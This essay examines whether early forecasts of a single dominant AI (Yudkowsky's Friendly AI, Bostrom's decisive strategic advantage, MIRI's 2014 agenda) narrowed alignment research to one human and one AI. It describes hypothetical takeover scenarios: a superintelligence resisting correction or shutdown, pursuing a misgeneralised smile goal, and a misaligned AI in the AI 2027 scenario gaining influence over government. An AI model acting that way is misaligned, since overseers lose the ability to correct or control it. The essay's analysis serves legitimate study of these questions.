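# How the expectation of a single dominant AI shaped the one-human, one-AI framing of alignment

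## The problem of one human and one AI, and the idea of a single dominant AI

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what the people it serves want, or ought to want. Technical researchers have mostly studied the smallest case, in which one person gives instructions and one AI carries them out. Many early writers on alignment also expected one AI system to pull far ahead of all the others and end up controlling the future. This expectation may have led researchers to focus on the case of one person and one AI. If it did, and if the expectation was wrong, much of their work may have been too narrow for a time when people's AI agents increasingly interact with other people's agents.

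### One person and one assistant

Suppose a woman asks an AI assistant to order her dinner for under 20 dollars. She doesn't mention that she hates olives, or that she would happily pay 22 for something good. An assistant that takes her literally may order a cheap olive pizza. To order what she wants, it has to infer her preferences from her past orders or ask her. She also has to be able to tell whether it did well, which is much harder with a tax return than with a dinner.

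Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which an agent acts on behalf of a person or group, the principal. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, applies the idea to AI and sorts the failures along three axes. On the objectives axis, the system's goal differs from the real one (the olive pizza). On the information axis, the principal can't see or check what the system is doing (the tax return). The principals axis concerns whose goals count, since a system can perform almost perfectly and transparently and still serve one group at the expense of another. LaCroix separates the axes for analysis but holds that they interact in practice. His example is predictive policing, where biased arrest records distort the objective and the communities that suffer most have the least opportunity to correct it.

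The two-party problem still involves objectives and information, but it sets aside the question of whose goals count. One formal version is the assistance game, a model in which a robot tries to maximise a human's reward without knowing at first what that reward is. Assuming a single principal is a simplification, even when the task is ordering dinner. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the developer, the deploying organisation, the operator and the end user may all have a claim on one agent's behaviour. The company that supplies a dinner-ordering assistant, for example, may well prefer that the user order from its partner restaurants.

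### Takeoff, decisive advantage and singletons

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. *AI Takeoff*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, describes a soft takeoff as one in which an AI improves itself over years or decades, perhaps because its learning needs too much hardware or has to wait for feedback from the real world. A hard takeoff is much faster. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in ability caused by AI improving AI. People sometimes use "foom" for any takeoff, but strictly it means an intelligence explosion in which one small project outgrows the rest of the world.

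How fast a takeoff goes and how many projects share in it are different matters. If ten companies all went through a very fast takeoff in the same week, the world would have ten very powerful AIs. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in *The Polarity Problem*, make this precise. They call an outcome unipolar if a single superintelligence shapes the future and multipolar if several do. (Other writers apply the words more broadly, to the number of actors who control the most capable AI.) In their model the first AI prepares an attack that would permanently disempower its rivals, while the second prepares a defence. Both need the same time T to become capable of either. The second starts later by a lag L, the attack takes a further time A, and the defence takes a further time D. The attack is ready at T + A and the defence at L + T + D, so the outcome is unipolar exactly when

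A < L + D.

T has dropped out. A unipolar outcome is almost certain with an average lag of 60 time units, an attack time of 6, a defence time of 3, and a modest spread around each. Its probability falls to about 0.3% with a lag of 15 and an attack time of 30.

The cancellation depends on both AIs having the same T, and speed can still matter in other ways. Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, suggests that a leader extends its lead only if its capability's doubling time is much shorter than its lead over the next competitor. If training a successor takes three to six months, a leader in a close race completes very few rounds of self-improvement before the others catch up.

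In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) adds a stricter definition, which requires effective countermeasures against every possible move by one's opponents. A technology that would have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now, as the reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes. Dominating the world may also be much harder than threatening to destroy it. Bostrom argued that the first superintelligence could gain such an advantage and use it to take control, though *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) argues against treating that as certain.

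Bostrom thought such a winner might form a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. A superintelligent machine could be a singleton, but so could a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic. Even a moral code could produce one, if everybody adopted it and it enforced itself. By the same reasoning, a treaty system would qualify if it could hold every state to its terms and put down any challenge. A singleton could also contain a wide variety of agents with conflicting goals, as a liberal democracy does now.

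For Bostrom, all singletons share the ability to solve global coordination problems such as arms races. He thought it more likely than not that Earth-originating life would eventually form a singleton, but he also warned that if one goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it. His reasons for expecting a singleton include the possibility that a technological breakthrough gives one agency a decisive lead, and the long historical trend from bands of hunter-gatherers to nation states and international bodies, which has nothing to do with AI. Someone could therefore accept his conclusion and still expect millions of AIs of similar power, all living under one world republic.

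Later writers use "singleton" more narrowly than Bostrom, and not always consistently. Millidge uses it for one AI that controls everything. *Scenarios and branch points* lists international treaties among the things that could keep the world multipolar, but a treaty with enough force behind it would create a singleton in Bostrom's sense. The phrase "a single dominant AI" is safer when that is the intended meaning.

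### Four combinations of humans and AIs

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, named the possible combinations of one or multiple humans with one or multiple AIs, always putting the number of humans first.

| Label | The dinner order | A larger case |
|---|---|---|
| Single/single | One person and one assistant | A dictator with the only powerful AI |
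| Single/multi | One person, with separate agents to choose, order and pay | One company running a team of coding agents |
| Multi/single | Four flatmates who share one assistant and one bill | A dominant AI that serves all of humanity |
| Multi/multi | Four flatmates, each with an assistant, filling one shared cart | Competing firms' trading programs in one market |

The "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 showed what can go wrong in the multi/multi case. Interactions between trading programs that belonged to competing firms set off a sudden, severe fall in US stock prices.

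How many humans and AIs a situation involves is partly a matter of convention. Critch and Krueger allow an institution to count as one human if it is organised and united enough for an AI system to model it that way, but they leave open when that is justified. Counting AIs raises the same difficulty. Some writers expect a "patchwork AGI", in which general ability arises from many less general AI agents working together. This could count as one AI or many, depending on where one sets the boundary of a single system.

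The number of AIs can matter a lot even when the humans and their wishes stay the same. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) simulated groups of 4 to 16 researchers who shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. Either a single agent served everybody (multi/single), or each researcher had a separate agent and the agents could message one another (multi/multi). With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the single agent achieved 64% of the best possible value and the team of agents achieved 30%. With Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 32% and 12%. Current models were able to handle each request, so the loss came from coordination rather than a lack of skill. Part of the loss came from many agents in larger teams doing nothing: 66% of the Sonnet 5 agents acted in teams of four, but only 10% did in teams of sixteen.

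So an AI that serves one person well doesn't necessarily serve a group well when everyone has one. It is less clear that the multi/multi case needs its own science. Paliskara and colleagues also simulated a fully booked clinic in which each patient's agent sought an urgent appointment. Better instructions to each agent raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for a single agent that served all the patients. Perhaps telling each agent how to behave around the others closes much of the gap. But those instructions were specific to the clinic, and somebody had to work out what they should be.

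### Why one dominant AI does not mean one human

If the early forecast is right and one AI comes to control everything, it will still face billions of people who disagree about religion, how to treat animals, and who should own what. This is the multi/single case. Millidge, describing how such a future could go well, says the AI might serve either one reasonably selfless person or humanity's collective interest. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a version of the latter called coherent extrapolated volition, in which a single AI has all of humanity as its principal. The AI would act on what people would want if they knew more and thought better, where those wants agree.

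The expectation of a single dominant AI can therefore explain why people wrote about one AI, but it doesn't by itself explain why they wrote about one human. If anything, it should have made the problem of disagreement among humans harder to postpone, because people who disliked what the dominant AI did would have no other AI to turn to.

The expectation of a single dominant AI could connect to the one-human, one-AI framing in this way: if one project wins the race, its members choose what the AI is for, and they might look like a single principal. This link seems fairly weak to me in general, because Critch and Krueger give good reasons to doubt that the members would stay united. They may fall out once they see how much is at stake, and outsiders will want a share of the control.

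Expecting many AIs can also lead someone to focus on the single/single problem. If each person or firm has its own AI, they might think that courts, markets and elections will keep settling disputes between the owners, much as they do now. AI researchers would then only have to make each AI serve its owner.

### How an expectation could shape a research problem

Some evidence supports the suspicion that the forecast shaped the research. Millidge writes that the classic alignment literature almost always assumed a single AI in complete control, and Critch and Krueger observed in 2020 that technical safety research had focused primarily on single/single delegation, in which one human delegates to one AI. Millidge's remark is one writer's impression rather than a count of papers, and even if both observations are right, they show only that the expectation and the framing occurred together, which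 at least three different histories could explain.

The expectation of a single dominant AI could be a premise the argument depends on. For example, the claim that alignment has to succeed on the first attempt follows if the first powerful AI takes permanent control. But Millidge points out that if many AIs of similar power exist, people can learn from the failures of one and do better with the next.

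One way to find such a premise is to change the number of AIs and see which conclusions change. The podcast host Daniel Filan did this in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview about a detailed scenario of AI takeover that Lifland co-wrote. In the scenario, a misaligned AI stays inside the company that built it instead of escaping, because influence over the leading company brings influence over the government. Filan suggested that with three evenly matched companies, each AI might influence only a third of the government. Lifland agreed that the situation would be different, and better in terms of concentration of power, but he expected winner-take-all pressures to grow as AIs became more capable. He wasn't sure whether having three companies would make escape more attractive or less.

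Alternatively, the expectation of a single dominant AI could motivate work on the one-human, one-AI problem without shaping the problem itself. If the first powerful AI decides everything, then getting any AI to do what any person wants becomes extremely urgent, and a funder who believes this will pay for the work. A researcher who expects a thousand AIs could study the same problem with the same mathematics, but might give it lower priority.

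Alternatively, the expectation may have played no part, and researchers may have begun with one human and one AI because that was the simplest case they couldn't yet solve. Critch and Krueger offer roughly this explanation, though only as a guess ("perhaps for this reason"). They call the single/single focus tempting and perhaps conceptually simpler, and they note that getting an AI to do what even one person wants is still difficult in many domains.

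The most direct evidence is what authors wrote about their own reasons. This evidence is limited because authors often use a paper's introduction to give the reason most likely to persuade readers, and an author who never mentions takeoff may still have had it in mind.

The mathematics gives firmer evidence, because a result that depends on the absence of rival AIs must include that condition somewhere. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's inequality includes the rival, as L and D. An assistance game has a human, a robot and an unknown reward, and its definition doesn't specify whether the robot is powerful enough to take over the world. But the equations would be the same whether their author feared a takeover or wanted a tractable exercise, so we can't tell from them why the author chose to model one human and one robot.

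One way to test whether the expectation of a single dominant AI led to the framing is to look at what people who expected many AIs chose to study. If they also began with one human and one AI, people could arrive at the framing without expecting a dominant AI. If they studied bargaining, law or the design of markets instead, the expectation probably influenced the framing. The comparison is imperfect because an economist who expects many AIs will study markets partly out of training, and anyone writing in 2026 has seen several companies sell rival AI agents, which nobody writing in 2005 had. The best evidence comes from people who had the same training as those who expected a single dominant AI, and wrote at about the same time, but did not share the forecast.

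## Yudkowsky's Friendly AI and the first research agenda of his institute

Eliezer Yudkowsky expected a single dominant AI and wrote at length about what researchers should do in response. If that forecast shaped the one-human, one-AI framing, its influence should show in his work. He did most of this work at the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He called the subject Friendly AI, meaning AI that benefits people and doesn't harm them, even after it becomes far more intelligent than they are.

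Yudkowsky's default scenario in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) was that one "seed" AI, designed to improve itself, would become superintelligent and gain nearly absolute physical power over the world. He gave caution and the high stakes as reasons for planning around this scenario, but he also thought it was the most likely one.

### From self-improvement to a single winner

Yudkowsky (2007) posted a fuller version of the argument as a draft chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, which appeared in a book the following year. It starts from a limit on human progress. Scientists build on one another's discoveries, but their brains are much like those of ten thousand years ago. An AI might be able to rewrite the code it thinks with, which could make it better at rewriting code.

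Whether this leads to an explosion depends on how many further improvements each improvement makes possible. Yudkowsky compares the process with the first self-sustaining nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 by stacking layers of uranium and graphite. Any chain reaction died away until the team added the 57th layer, when it could sustain itself, although the physicists had been adding material at a steady pace throughout.

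Let k be the average number of further improvements that one improvement to an AI makes possible. A single improvement then leads to a total of

1 + k + k² + k³ + …

which equals 1/(1 − k) if k is less than 1. Yudkowsky contrasts k = 0.9994 with k = 1.0006. At 0.9994, one improvement leads to about 1,670 in all and then progress stops. At 1.0006 it never stops. Researchers could cross from one side to the other while making the same modest progress as the year before.

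Yudkowsky thought an AI could also leap ahead without rewriting itself. Natural selection acted on our ancestors fairly steadily for millions of years, yet humans went from caves to skyscrapers within a few tens of thousands of years. A promising demonstration might also attract 100 million dollars of investment, which would pay to run the same program with a thousand times as much computing power.

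Transistors are much faster than neurons, and a human-like mind running a million times faster would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. It would still need fast tools to affect the world. Yudkowsky imagined it designing proteins, getting laboratories to make them, and using them to build molecular machines, all within about a week of becoming able to predict how proteins fold. He stressed that this was only a scenario he had thought of, and that a smarter mind might find a better route.

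If the leap is that large and that fast, the future depends mainly on which AI makes it first. Yudkowsky calls this a first-mover effect and gives humans as an example. Chimpanzees are very close evolutionary relatives of ours, but we crossed some threshold a little earlier and ended up with all the technology.

The reactor is an example of steady inputs producing a sudden jump. It isn't evidence that k is above 1 for AI, or that k stays the same as the easy improvements run out. It also doesn't address Millidge's point about slow training runs, since a round of fission takes a tiny fraction of a second. Yudkowsky admitted he couldn't do a precise calculation, but he thought sharp jumps were likely. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the point in 2008, and Bostrom later argued in more detail that the first superintelligence could take control.

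### Getting it right the first time

Suppose programmers train an AI to make people smile. While the AI is weak, it can only get smiles by doing things people like, so every test goes well. Once it can build molecular machines, it may be able to satisfy its goal much more fully by covering the solar system with tiny smiling faces. The tests couldn't reveal this because the programmers ran them before the AI had that option.

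By then it would also be too late to correct the AI, since a superintelligence with the wrong goal would resist and probably win. So Yudkowsky ruled out any design that relies on programmers watching or rewriting the AI against its will, threatening it with military force, or controlling a button that rewards it. He also told designers to assume the AI has full access to its own source code. The only protection he trusted was an AI that doesn't want to hurt people.

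Only part of this argument depends on the forecast of a single dominant AI. The demand for success at the first attempt depends on it, through the first-mover effect. But an AI in a world with many AIs could also pass its tests and then fail when it gains new options.

Yudkowsky then classified strategies by how many people would have to cooperate for them to work. A local strategy needs only one group with enough talent and money. A majoritarian strategy, such as a law requiring AI developers to report how they keep their systems friendly, needs most people to comply, and it works only if the few who don't can't cause a global catastrophe. A unanimous strategy needs everybody to cooperate, and he regarded it as impossible.

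Under a first-mover effect, one group could in principle solve the whole problem by building the first AI well. Yudkowsky called this the difficult local scenario and planned around it. He argued that a plan made for slow-growing AIs would fail catastrophically if there were a sudden leap, while preparations for a leap should still be useful if AI grew slowly. Researchers could then switch to making most AIs friendly.

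This reasoning favours a small research institute over a political campaign. In Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky told the funder that civilisation didn't seem to be handling the problem and summed up the mission as "just go do it". The plan was to recruit people who could map the theoretical problems and to raise the money to pay them.

The chapter does describe one disastrous scenario with many AIs, in which a single hostile AI could destroy humanity despite all the friendly AIs already in existence. Every AI anybody ever built would then have to be friendly. Yudkowsky said that in this case we are doomed, since someone will eventually build a hostile one, and he was glad that it seemed unlikely. He gave the scenario little space, although it is the many-AI case in which his own work would help least.

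### Is absolute power a conservative assumption?

Someone who doubts the forecast could still accept Yudkowsky's research plan, because he also called it a conservative engineering assumption that the AI would have absolute power. Just as a bridge designed for tanks will also carry a minivan, an AI that remains friendly when it could do anything should remain friendly when it is running a city's traffic lights.

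For one AI considered alone, this is mostly right. A weaker AI has fewer ways to do harm, so if it wouldn't choose any of the harmful options with all of them available, it shouldn't choose one from a shorter list. (It might still cause accidents through incompetence, which a superintelligence would avoid.)

The argument stops working when the harm comes from several AIs together. Ten countries might fish the same sea, each with an AI that manages its fleet exactly as its government wishes. If no country can trust the others to hold back, each AI may catch as much as it can, and the fish run out. A single AI with absolute power over the sea would set a limit and enforce it. Testing that AI for friendliness would not show whether ten of them could reach an agreement. An all-powerful AI also never has to decide whether to give in to blackmail, or how to convince a rival that it will keep a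 promise.

Yudkowsky had noticed at least part of this in 2001, when he drew up tables of conservative and nonconservative assumptions for someone designing a Friendly AI. One conservative assumption is that the AI has its own advanced nanotechnology, and so much more power than anyone else that the designer can't assume game theory applies. This is a sensible warning against relying on a balance of power to keep an AI honest. But in another table, the *nonconservative* assumption is that there is a single AI, and the conservative one is that there are many AIs with different goals, which might form a society or evolve. In that table, he also included the assumption that one unfriendly AI among millions could severely damage humanity as one the designer should make.

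Yudkowsky didn't follow the second table very far. He thought that a population of evolving AIs would make friendliness substantially harder, and he warned that one can always make assumptions so conservative that the problem becomes impossible. Stopping there is reasonable if one also believes that a single AI is the most likely outcome, but for somebody who expects many AIs, it leaves out much of what could go wrong. Without the forecast of a single dominant AI, the engineering argument can still justify studying a very powerful AI, but not studying only one.

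### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) set out how a single dominant AI could serve all of humanity (the multi/single case). Yudkowsky never intended such an AI to serve one person.

Yudkowsky explains volition with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is in it, when it is actually in box B. Fred decides to take box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is to have box B. For harder questions, the AI would have to extrapolate much further and predict what Fred would want after years of learning and argument with other people.

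The AI would do this for everybody and look for agreement. Unlike in an ordinary vote, a strong, settled wish held by 10% of people might block a weak, confused wish held by 60%. Yudkowsky also wanted to make it easier for the extrapolated wishes to forbid something than to demand it. If the wishes were too chaotic to predict, the AI would stop and call a programmer, or shut down safely. If they were clear enough, they could replace the whole procedure with another. He was still changing the rules as he wrote the essay, and left some of the changes visible.

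Yudkowsky considered having the AI grant each individual their own wish, which would have been closer to a world in which each person has an AI. He rejected this as a starting point because a collective procedure could later decide to hand power to individuals, but individuals with separate, protected shares would have no way to change the rules between them. The programmers would have to get those rules right for all time. They would also have to decide in advance who counts as an individual, including whether infants and perhaps chimpanzees do.

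Yudkowsky gave the programmers no larger say than anyone else. One of his reasons was to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the AI's initial design. If an AI will count everyone's wishes whoever builds it, people gain less by building it first. To test his rules, he asked what advice he would give to al-Qaeda programmers who were about to create a superintelligence and sincerely wanted to avoid a mistake. He couldn't expect them to adopt his values, but he could ask them to include all of humanity, and he thought they would ask the same of him.

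Yudkowsky discusses an obvious danger in the proposal. If 80% of people turned out to be selfish even after extrapolation, they might vote to exclude the other 20%. He refused to add a bill of rights to prevent this, because the programmers would then be imposing their own values on everyone. He would allow only a final check by someone who could switch the AI off but not steer it.

The one human in the framing seems to have come from the order in which Yudkowsky wanted to solve the problems, not from his vision of the future. He thought that arguing about what the AI should do was easy, enjoyable and useless without the technical ability to make an AI do anything in particular. On his readers' mailing list, he set a price for speculating about what humanity's extrapolated wishes would be, charging 10 dollars for 48 hours or 1,000 dollars for a pass until superintelligence arrived. Researchers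 could meanwhile work on how an AI acquires goals and keeps them as it changes itself, and that work is much the same whether the goals belong to one person or eight billion.

### The 2014 research agenda

Ten years later the institute published a list of technical problems, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014). Soares and Fallenstein call a smarter-than-human system aligned if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. They chose problems that researchers could make progress on immediately, that few others were studying, that would help with alignment in particular, and that would be unsafe to leave to an AI. None of these criteria concerned the number of AIs.

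| Topic | Central problem | With many AIs |
|---|---|---|
| World-models | Learning about a world that contains the learner | Other AIs are in the world too |
| Decision theory | Working out what would happen if the agent acted differently | More important, as others predict the agent's choice |
| Logical uncertainty | Reasoning when there is no time to work out every consequence | Much the same |
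| Reasoning about successors | Trusting a system smarter than oneself | Each AI may build successors |
| Error tolerance | Accepting correction from programmers | Other AIs might stop one that resists |
| Value learning | Learning what the operators want | Different operators may want incompatible things |

The work on world-models starts from an idealised learner that observes the world from outside. A real AI runs on a computer inside that world, so it can be damaged or copied. Its goals also have to still apply when its theories change. If programmers tell it to make diamonds and define them by their atoms, it has to identify what corresponds to those atoms in whatever physics it later adopts. These problems can arise even if the AI is one of many and never improves itself.

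Logical uncertainty also does not depend on the forecast. Someone may know exactly how a complicated machine works and still not know which chute a ball will come out of, because tracing every gear would take too long. Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows all the logical consequences of what it believes. A superintelligence would have to reason without that assumption, as would any ordinary program with limited time.

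The topic closest to Yudkowsky's scenario is reasoning about successors. An AI that designs a smarter one can't check everything the new AI will do, because if it could, the new AI wouldn't be smarter. It might instead try to prove that its successor reasons soundly. But a sufficiently powerful formal system can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, and an AI that reasons "my successor thinks as I do, and I am sound, so my successor is sound" runs into a contradiction. The problem assumes the half of the forecast in which AIs build better AIs, but not that a single AI wins, since many competing AIs could each face it.

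Error tolerance includes the shutdown problem. Programmers want an AI that turns itself off when they press a button, and that neither stops them from pressing it nor tricks them into pressing it. The problem is much more urgent if the AI can acquire its own hardware and defeat anyone who tries to stop it. Other AIs of similar power might help the programmers. But the formal problem has one agent and one button, and it would be worth solving even for an AI of modest power with many rivals.

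An AI that learns values from examples of happy people labelled as good may conclude that it should build smiling puppets. Soares and Fallenstein wanted such an AI to notice that its examples don't distinguish happy people from puppets, and to ask which was meant. They wrote about learning the preferences of "its operators", and added in a footnote that these could be those of all humans, or of all sapient creatures. They expected researchers to need a solution to value learning whichever group was the right one. They warned that giving a few operators total control over a superintelligence would create an enormous moral hazard, but left it largely to philosophers to decide whose preferences the AI should learn.

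So none of the six topics depends on there being no rival AIs, and only reasoning about successors depends on AIs improving themselves or building better ones. The forecast appears much more clearly in the argument for doing the work early. Soares and Fallenstein cite the intelligence explosion, describe AIs with a dominant ability to determine the future, and argue that the theory has to be developed before such AIs are built.

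The expectation of a single dominant AI may also explain why the agenda has no topic on how AIs with different owners should bargain, or on what laws or institutions would keep them peaceful. The preference for neglected problems would also explain the gap. Soares and Fallenstein left out program verification because many people were already working on it, and they might have left out game theory for the same reason, though they didn't explicitly say so.

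### Cooperation between programs

The institute's work on the prisoner's dilemma is the best evidence that it did not consider only a single AI. In this game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1 point instead of the 2 they would have got by cooperating.

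Now suppose that each player submits a program to play for them, and that each program can read the other's code. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program while the other's stays the same. The simplest cooperative example is a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. If both players submit it, they get 2 each. But it's fragile, because an extra space in one copy is enough to make both defect.

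*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), by Bárász, Christiano, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and colleagues, presented a more robust solution. Its program FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects.

When FairBot plays against FairBot, each program cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which seems circular. Löb's theorem resolves this. It says that if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P. Let P be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot. If P were provable, FairBot would find the proof and cooperate, which would make P true. The system can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it can prove P. Given enough time to search, both programs find a proof and cooperate.

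FairBot never gets 0 points, because it cooperates only after proving that its opponent will too (assuming that the formal system proves only true statements). For the same reason, no program can get 3 points by defecting while FairBot cooperates. Two FairBots are therefore in equilibrium, since neither player could beat the 2 points from mutual cooperation by switching to another program. However, FairBot misses some chances to score 3 points, since it cooperates even with a program that cooperates with everybody. A second program, PrudentBot, avoids this by also requiring a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It still cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself.

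This research considers several AIs that might have different owners and goals, and it came from people central to the supposedly single-AI tradition. It has clear limits as a plan for real systems, because nobody can prove this sort of thing about a large neural network, and a company may refuse to show its code to a competitor. The prisoner's dilemma also has just one obvious cooperative outcome, whereas two AIs dividing a market or a fishery would first have to agree on which deal to cooperate on.

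Soares and Fallenstein put the result under decision theory, as a new way to study what would happen if an agent acted differently. Their main example is an agent that plays against an exact copy of itself. Under standard causal reasoning, the agent should defect because its choice can't affect the copy's, even though the copy will make the same choice. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that this could be called game theory, but say they want a procedure by which a single agent identifies its best action. They treat other AIs more as a hard test of that agent's reasoning than as a social problem to solve.

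The institute's researchers also worked on reflective oracles. Two equally powerful agents can't fully simulate each other, because each simulation would have to contain the other. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle, and it answers at random where a definite answer would create a paradox. Agents with access to one can reason about other agents as capable as they are.

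### Why the field kept one agent and one principal

*Power dynamics as a blind spot or blurry spot* (Critch, 2021) gives a short history of why people around the institute paid so little attention to situations with many humans and many AIs. Critch had long been part of this community, and he labelled each part of his account by how well he could support it.

He said the institute began with the simplest case, and he classed this point as publicly verifiable. The institute was trying to establish itself as a research organisation and needed precise problems. One agent with one principal was a conceptually simple start, and mathematicians learn to begin with the simplest nontrivial example. The choice of problem is on record. This motive, which has nothing to do with takeoff, is harder to verify but fits the 2014 agenda well.

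Critch also wrote that influential people deliberately avoided discussing competition over AI, and that he had sometimes done so too. He described this account as based on "somewhat-publicly verifiable" facts. The people who avoided the subject feared that companies and governments might begin to fight over a powerful AI if they started asking whose values it would have. Critch quoted Yudkowsky as saying that there had once been a fragile sense of common purpose, which Yudkowsky had to defend whenever someone sniffed and asked "Friendly to who?" Yudkowsky held Elon Musk a little responsible for destroying that sense of purpose.

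The 2004 essay supports this account, since one of its stated aims was to avoid a fight over the AI's design. It also suggests that the forecast of a single dominant AI had an indirect influence. If one AI will decide everything, asking who controls it could start a dangerous race. Someone who expected many AIs of similar power would have less reason to avoid raising the question.

Critch speculated that the institute's friends may have defended its one-agent problem too strongly because they were protecting a young institution from ridicule. In 2015 prominent researchers such as Andrew Ng were comparing worries about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Critch also suspected that a general aversion to politics played a part, which he called a mixture of observation and speculation. He recalled that when he warned fellow students about extinction, they used to ask who would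 decide how safe AI should be. He came to hear such questions as a distraction, until around 2015 he began to think they were part of the problem.

Paul Christiano, a co-author of the paper on FairBot, disputed the premise in a reply to the post. He roughly estimated that less than 2% of the work at NeurIPS 2020, a leading machine learning conference, concerned scenarios with many AIs. He guessed that the share was 10 to 20% in the community Critch was criticising, counting work on bargaining, game theory among AIs and alignment schemes with several principals. He noted that its members did this work even though many of them expected an unusually unipolar world, an expectation he mostly didn't share.

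He thought that Critch had combined two activities. He said the community often studied how conflict between AIs could leave everybody worse off, but mostly avoided trying to change who holds power. In his view, an aversion to politics would explain only that avoidance.

Critch accepted that his community did better than ordinary machine learning researchers, but he was comparing it with the people most skilled at gaining and using power, since he expected them to shape the future. Christiano's figures are inconclusive because they are quick guesses, and because most papers at NeurIPS have nothing to do with the long-term future of AI, which makes that conference a low bar. Still, the figures make it hard to believe that expecting one AI stopped people from thinking about several. But even at 20%, four-fifths of the community's work was about something else, and the two men later disagreed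 about whether the case of one AI and one person should come first.

Yudkowsky has come to rely less on the assumption of a single winner. In *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of reasons to expect catastrophe, he considered a world of twenty superintelligences with different goals. He expected them to cooperate with each other but not with humanity, partly because humans can't reliably reason about a superintelligence's code and so can't join the kind of agreement that FairBot makes. As its title suggests, his 2025 book with Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, applies its warning to anyone who builds a superintelligence, whether or not others have built one too. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI ethics if someone builds it will we all die* found the book's argument too contested among experts to judge comfortably. If Yudkowsky is right about the twenty, people who expect many superintelligences have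 as much reason as he did in 2001 to worry first about whether anyone can align even one.

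## Bostrom's argument that the first superintelligence could take control

Yudkowsky's first-mover effect left open how big a head start the first superintelligence would need and what it would do with one. Bostrom addressed both questions in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He thought AI probably wouldn't stay near human level for long, and that a quick takeoff would leave one project far ahead of the rest. He also thought an AI in that position would be more likely than a human government to take permanent control.

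### The speed of the takeoff

Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it is over in minutes, hours or days. Governments could negotiate treaties and build new kinds of security during a slow takeoff, but a fast one would leave people time to do little more than carry out plans they had already made.

The speed depends on how much skilled effort goes into improving the AI, which Bostrom calls optimisation power, and on how hard the AI is to improve, which he calls recalcitrance:

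rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

He expected the effort to rise steeply. A promising project attracts money and staff, and eventually the AI starts doing the work itself. At what he calls the crossover, the AI begins to contribute more to its own improvement than everyone else put together. He also saw several reasons recalcitrance could be low near human level. If a single missing insight is holding an AI back, finding it might take the AI from below human ability to far above it. An AI that can read might absorb much of the internet, and its owners might buy it more computers.

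Bostrom illustrates this with a calculation. He assumes that before the crossover people put in a constant effort and the AI's capacity doubles every 18 months, roughly as computers improved in the past. Constant effort produces exponential growth only if the AI gets easier to improve in proportion to its capacity. The AI then adds its own effort, which equals the humans' at the crossover and grows with its capacity. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and a thousandfold increase takes just under 18 months.

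### The gap between leader and follower

Bostrom estimated how far ahead a leader would be by looking at six technology races between the United States and the Soviet Union. The loser was behind by about 49 months for the atomic bomb, 36 for the hydrogen bomb, 4 for satellites, 1 for human spaceflight, 4 for intercontinental missiles and 60 for missiles with several independently aimed warheads. A takeoff lasting a few days would fit inside any of these gaps, so the first project would probably finish before the second began. If the takeoff lasted decades, several projects would go through it at the same time.

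In a moderate takeoff, the leading project might or might not get far enough ahead to take control. In Bostrom's example, a project needs nine months to get from human level to the crossover and another three to reach strong superintelligence. A rival is six months behind. Their takeoffs overlap for six months, but the leader becomes superintelligent three months before the rival reaches the crossover.

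Projects behind the leader can usually catch up by copying it. Bostrom thought this might stop working if they fell too far behind, as a cyclist who drops well back loses the shelter of the riders in front. An AI running its own project would also be harder to copy, because it would have no disgruntled employees to sell its secrets.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's inequality, A < L + D, seems to contradict Bostrom because it does not include the length of the takeoff. The two accounts agree if a fast takeoff also produces an AI that can attack quickly. A faster takeoff would then shorten the attack time A but not the lag L, which depends on when the projects started. Once A is shorter than L, the leader wins however small D, the time its rival needs to prepare a defence, is.

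### From a lead to permanent control

The United States had the only nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 but didn't use them to create a singleton. Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann were among those who favoured launching or threatening a first strike to stop the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. The US government instead proposed the Baruch Plan in 1946, under which an international agency would have controlled nuclear technology. Stalin rejected it because other countries could easily have outvoted the Soviet Union and its allies.

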